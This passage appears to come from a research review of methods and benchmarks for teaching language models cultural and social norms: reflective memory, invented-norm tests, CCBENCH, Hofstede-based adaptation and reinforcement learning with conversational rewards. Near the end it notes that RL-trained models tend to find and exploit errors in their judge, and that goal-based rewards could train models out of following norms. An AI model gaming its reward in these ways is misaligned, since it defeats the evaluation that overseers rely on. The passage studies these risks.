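A session lasts up to four turns. Gemma4-31B then judges the transcript against a checklist of the norms. The learner scores 1 if it showed all of them, 0 if it missed some without violating any, and −1 if it violated any. The average score is the share of sessions with full compliance minus the share with a violation. Reaching the goal doesn't affect the score, since a learner could comply fully and still argue its case badly.

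### Notes from earlier sessions

The researchers tested each learner in its default setup and with three aids. One aid, situational reasoning, had the learner write a sentence about the situation and applicable norms before each reply. Another was a memory of the other character's beliefs and desires, which the learner could update each turn.

The third, reflective memory, worked best. After a session, the learner rereads the transcript and sees how its score has changed. It then writes down general norms that would account for what happened:

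$$\mathcal{N}_t = R(\tau_t, x_t, \Delta r_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the transcript of session $t$, $x_t$ is the setting, $\Delta r_t$ is the change in score, and $R$ is the learner's own reasoning. An example norm is "Always present business cards with both hands". The learner is instructed to work out what happened, then why it mattered, and then what conduct people expect. Before the next session, the program finds the two most similar past sessions and adds their norms to the learner's prompt.

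| Learner | Default | Situational reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Reflective memory improved all six learners, and every improvement was statistically significant over three runs. This evidence is stronger than CLCA's survey result, which comes from one run per student. But only the two Gemma models ended with scores clearly above zero. Llama 3.1 8B, the student that gained most from CLCA, still violated norms slightly more often than it fully complied with them.

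Updating the memory at every turn made both Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify noise. A single cool reply could mean many things, and a model that updates its memory immediately may store the wrong interpretation.

These averages make the learning look more general than it was. Learners went through the same 50 scenarios per culture three times, and the scores for reflective memory come from the second and third rounds. In those rounds, one of the two sets of norms in the prompt always came from the learner's previous attempt at the same scenario. Most of the benefit also came early. A third round didn't consistently help, and in a longer run Gemma4-E4B rose from 0.21 in the first round to only 0.35 in the fifth.

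Reflective memory also helped when the speakers used Chinese, French, Japanese or Arabic instead of English, raising Gemma4-E4B's score from 0.12 to 0.33 and Qwen3-8B's from −0.15 to −0.06.

### Unseen scenarios and invented norms

Unseen scenarios are a fairer test of learning than repeated ones. Two learners, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-8B, used norms from their earlier sessions in new scenarios. Compared with having no memory, Gemma gained 0.12 on new scenarios and 0.21 on repeated ones, while Qwen gained 0.06 and 0.18. Perhaps half of Gemma's improvement and a third of Qwen's therefore carried over. Qwen did not improve on new Saudi scenarios.

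Even this doesn't prove that the learners acquired new norms, because the session might only have prompted them to use something from their training data about Japanese business meetings. To test this, the researchers rewrote 15 norms so that they contradicted common sense, such as "Pay respect to *children* in all situations." They named every character Agent 12345 and listed each one's culture as unknown. Gemma4-E4B's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03 with reflective memory.

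That gain is the most interesting result in the paper because prior knowledge of a culture cannot explain it. It is also one of the least certain, because there were only 15 scenarios and the upward trend from round to round was not statistically significant. Some of the norms also barely make sense, such as the norm that customers should express dissatisfaction and be rude, "often by tipping".

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested invented norms on a larger scale. A newcomer joins a simulated place such as a café, bringing the total to between six and ten agents. The others follow one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. Any agent that breaks the rule is marked for one step with a red X that all the agents can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete tasks in new situations by following the rule it thinks applies. The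 best of seven language models completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes.

The models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving an X themselves, but learned little from watching others follow the rule or get punished. This is discouraging for CLCA, whose student only sees other people's conduct. The comparison is loose, though, because a newcomer in *NormGym* has to work out a rule on the spot, while CLCA's student trains on hundreds of examples of norms it may already partly know.

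### How far to trust the judge

The results of the five-culture simulation depend on Gemma4-31B's verdicts. Two people checked 60 of these verdicts, and both agreed with 92% of them. When Qwen3-32B served as character and judge, both agreed with only 73%, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

In a separate check, people from each culture rated 20 scenarios from their own culture, 100 in total. They judged 96% acceptable and plausible, and 90% free of stereotyping. Most of the stereotypes concerned Japanese women. A check of 60 successful sessions using GPT-6 Luna found that the character had given away a norm in 8.3% of them, which would make some successes too easy.

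These checks are better than those on CLCA's training data, where two raters per country judged five conversations. But a plausible scenario can still test the wrong thing, and Liu and colleagues did not check the norms themselves, on the grounds that people had written them. The character also enforces its list more strictly than most people would; a real Stacey Wilson might forgive a vague first offer from someone she liked.

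### Inferring a norm and acting on it

A learner can fail because it never works out the norm, or because it knows the norm and doesn't follow it. To separate the two, the researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the learners' written norms were to the true ones. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, large and small models wrote norms of similar quality. The larger Gemma model behaved better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model did not behave better than its smaller counterpart. The researchers conclude that differences in behaviour reflect how well models use norms rather than how well they infer them.

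The differences between countries fit this interpretation. Most learners' inferred norms were closer to the true ones for China than for New Zealand, yet their behaviour was worst in the Chinese and Japanese scenarios and best in the New Zealand ones. Perhaps the New Zealand norms are close to the models' default behaviour, so the models don't need to infer much.

Similarity is a crude measure of correct inference, however, because two sentences on the same topic can require different behavior. For one Japanese scenario, the true norm was that the host often greets everyone with a short speech before business begins. Gemma4-E4B wrote that respect for the host's pace comes before eagerness to start the discussion. That is a reasonable guess, but someone following it might not know to expect a speech. Part of the apparent gap between knowing and doing could therefore come from norms that the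 learner got only roughly right.

Other studies have also found that models can know norms without following them. *NormAct* (2026) reports low compliance with unspoken norms when agents in simulated physical scenes receive no cue, and the NORMCRAFT experiments suggested the same. Reflective memory may help as NORMCRAFT's written norms did, by reminding the model of a norm when it has to act.

### Memory or changed weights

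Liu and colleagues left the learners' weights unchanged, although two of them had developed a method for fine-tuning models on culture. They argue that people learn norms from separate encounters and revise their ideas after each one. A learner can update its memory in the same way after a single conversation, whereas fine-tuning takes more computation and can overwrite or interfere with what the model already knows. These are good reasons, but the paper includes no fine-tuned learner, so it doesn't show that memory works better.

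Memory also changes how the model learns. It encounters a norm only through other people's conduct, but stores it as an explicit sentence and reads that sentence before acting. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, this is closer to recalling an explicit norm than to following an implicit one. The results show that a model can make implicit norms explicit and benefit from them, but not that it can absorb a norm through practice without a written rule, as CLCA intends.

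No CLCA-trained model took part in these sessions, so they provide no evidence for or against the method. Testing one would be easy, because Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B were students in the CLCA study and learners in this one, and both studies cover China and Japan. Researchers could add a CLCA adapter to each model and check whether it violates fewer Chinese and Japanese norms on first meeting, without notes. They could then add reflective memory to test whether the two methods together work better than either alone.

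The nearest published result is from *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained model weights on simulated conversations and then tested the models in conversation. The simulation covers ten regions of East and Southeast Asia. A simulated user asks an assistant for help over several turns and gradually reveals the cultural constraints. For example, a Malaysian Chinese father wants written terms from a hotel for a wedding tea ceremony. The assistant doesn't know that the judge has a list of taboos, which includes burning incense indoors at hotel banquets.

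A teacher model that could see the hidden criteria and taboos produced the training data. Fine-tuning on 27,860 of the best dialogues improved assistance in the simulation and scores on separate tests of cultural knowledge and safety. The improvement in the simulation is partly to be expected, because the same system produced the training and test conversations. The improvement on the separate tests is more convincing and supports the general idea of training on simulated dialogue. However, the model learns to advise people about their customs, while a CLCA student learns to play someone who follows them.

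### Norms signalled by a user's earlier conversations

An assistant usually has to work out which norms a user cares about from what the user happens to mention. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) created 60 simulated users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user accepts some of their culture's values and rejects others at random, so two Nepali users can want opposite things. *CCBENCH* therefore avoids the assumption, built into CLCA's data, that everyone in a country follows the same norms.

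GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations for each user. A filter removed statements of origin, but left cues such as "Namaste" or a mention of halal food. The model under test then answered 52 health questions per user, or 3,120 in all, and GPT-5.2 checked whether each answer suited that user's preferences. The results for GPT-5.2 itself, the best model overall when it had only the history, were:

| What the model received | Suited norms the user follows | Suited norms the user avoids |
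|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations, with a prompt to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The user's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The second column is weak evidence of adaptation, because generic advice given with no information about the user already suited 47% of the norms that the user avoids. The first column is more informative, and it shows that the conversations helped very little. The harmonic mean of the two rates was 0.115 with the conversation history and 0.309 with the norms stated outright. So the model missed many of the cues, but it also failed to act on most norms even when told them directly. For Afghan users, the harmonic mean averaged only 0.088.

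The low figures may overstate the problem. A sensible answer about a rash doesn't have to account for every custom that someone follows, even though the researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to most of the norms. The scoring is also fairly noisy. Two human annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one 64% of the time and the other 62%. The model also writes only one reply, despite the long history, so the test can't show whether it would recover after a mistake.

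### Culture that shifts during a conversation

*Don't Box Me In*, by Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), goes further and lets a speaker's cultural profile change from turn to turn. (The turn-by-turn memory that failed with the Llama models is an adaptation of this work.) Their method needs no training. At each turn, a model estimates which countries' communication styles best fit what the other person has said, and combines their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions:

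$$c_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_i q_{t,i}\,h_i + \lambda\,\hat{c}_t$$

Here $h_i$ is country $i$'s set of scores, $q_{t,i}$ is its current weight, and $\hat{c}_t$ is a direct estimate of the speaker's style. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much that estimate counts. The model then plans its reply using this profile and a record of what the speaker seems to believe and want.

On Sotopia's scenes, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 3.56 to 3.80 and Gemma4-26B's from 3.67 to 3.82. But the score for breaking social rules, the one closest to cultural norms, barely changed. On a scale from −10 to 0, it went from −0.14 to −0.12 for Qwen and from −0.21 to −0.23 for Gemma. Both models broke so few rules to begin with that there was almost no room for improvement.

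A second test measured how well models identified emotions across seven languages. On its text questions, Gemma3-12B scored 31.4 by default, 41.2 when the method used only the best-fitting country, and 41.9 with the full mixture. Treating culture as a mixture accounted for only 0.7 points of the 10.5-point gain.

The changing profile also probably does not represent culture. In one example, two prisoners decide whether to betray each other. One first stresses that a betrayer could go free, then worries about risk, and finally moves towards cooperation. The method classifies this as a shift from individualist to collectivist culture, but people from anywhere might change their minds that way. Hofstede's scores describe differences between countries, which a single speaker's mood or strategy can resemble by accident.

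### Training on the consequences of a conversation

Reinforcement learning could provide the social response that CLCA's training lacks. It rewards the model based on how a conversation went and, unlike a memory, changes the model's weights.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B play both characters in Sotopia scenes. GPT-5 scored each character at the end, and the total served as the reward. The trained model improved moderately on those scores when it talked with the original model. It improved more on skills that were not part of the reward, especially seeking compromise.

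A serious weakness of giving a single reward at the end is that a bad line earns credit if the conversation turns out well. Some models began to mix languages or repeat their instructions. Training was of little use until the researchers started from good example conversations, withheld credit from poor lines and stopped early when the problem became severe.

*SocialRL* deals with this by also rewarding individual turns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each line on six qualities, including progress towards the goal, attention to the relationship and staying in character:

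$$R_t = 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\,r_{t,i}$$

Here $r_{t,i}$ is the score for quality $i$ at turn $t$ and $w_{t,i}$ is its weight. The last turn also includes a reward for the final outcome. The weights favour rapport early in the conversation and goals in the middle. Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four sets of social scenes and four models. On one of the sets, Llama 3.1 8B went from 52.4% to 59.6%, and its relationship score also improved.

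Neither study trained or tested models on the norms of particular cultures. Sotopia's score for social rules was part of the reward in *One Model, All Roles*, but that score covers general rules of conduct. None of the six qualities in *SocialRL* refers to norms. Rewarding models for achieving goals could even train them out of following norms that require people to give up some of what they want.

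A culture-specific reward would have to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the reputation score from the five-culture simulation. A model trained on that score would learn from consequences without writing any rules down, which is closer to CLCA's original aim. But human evaluators rejected about one in twelve verdicts from the judge behind the score, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to find and exploit such errors.
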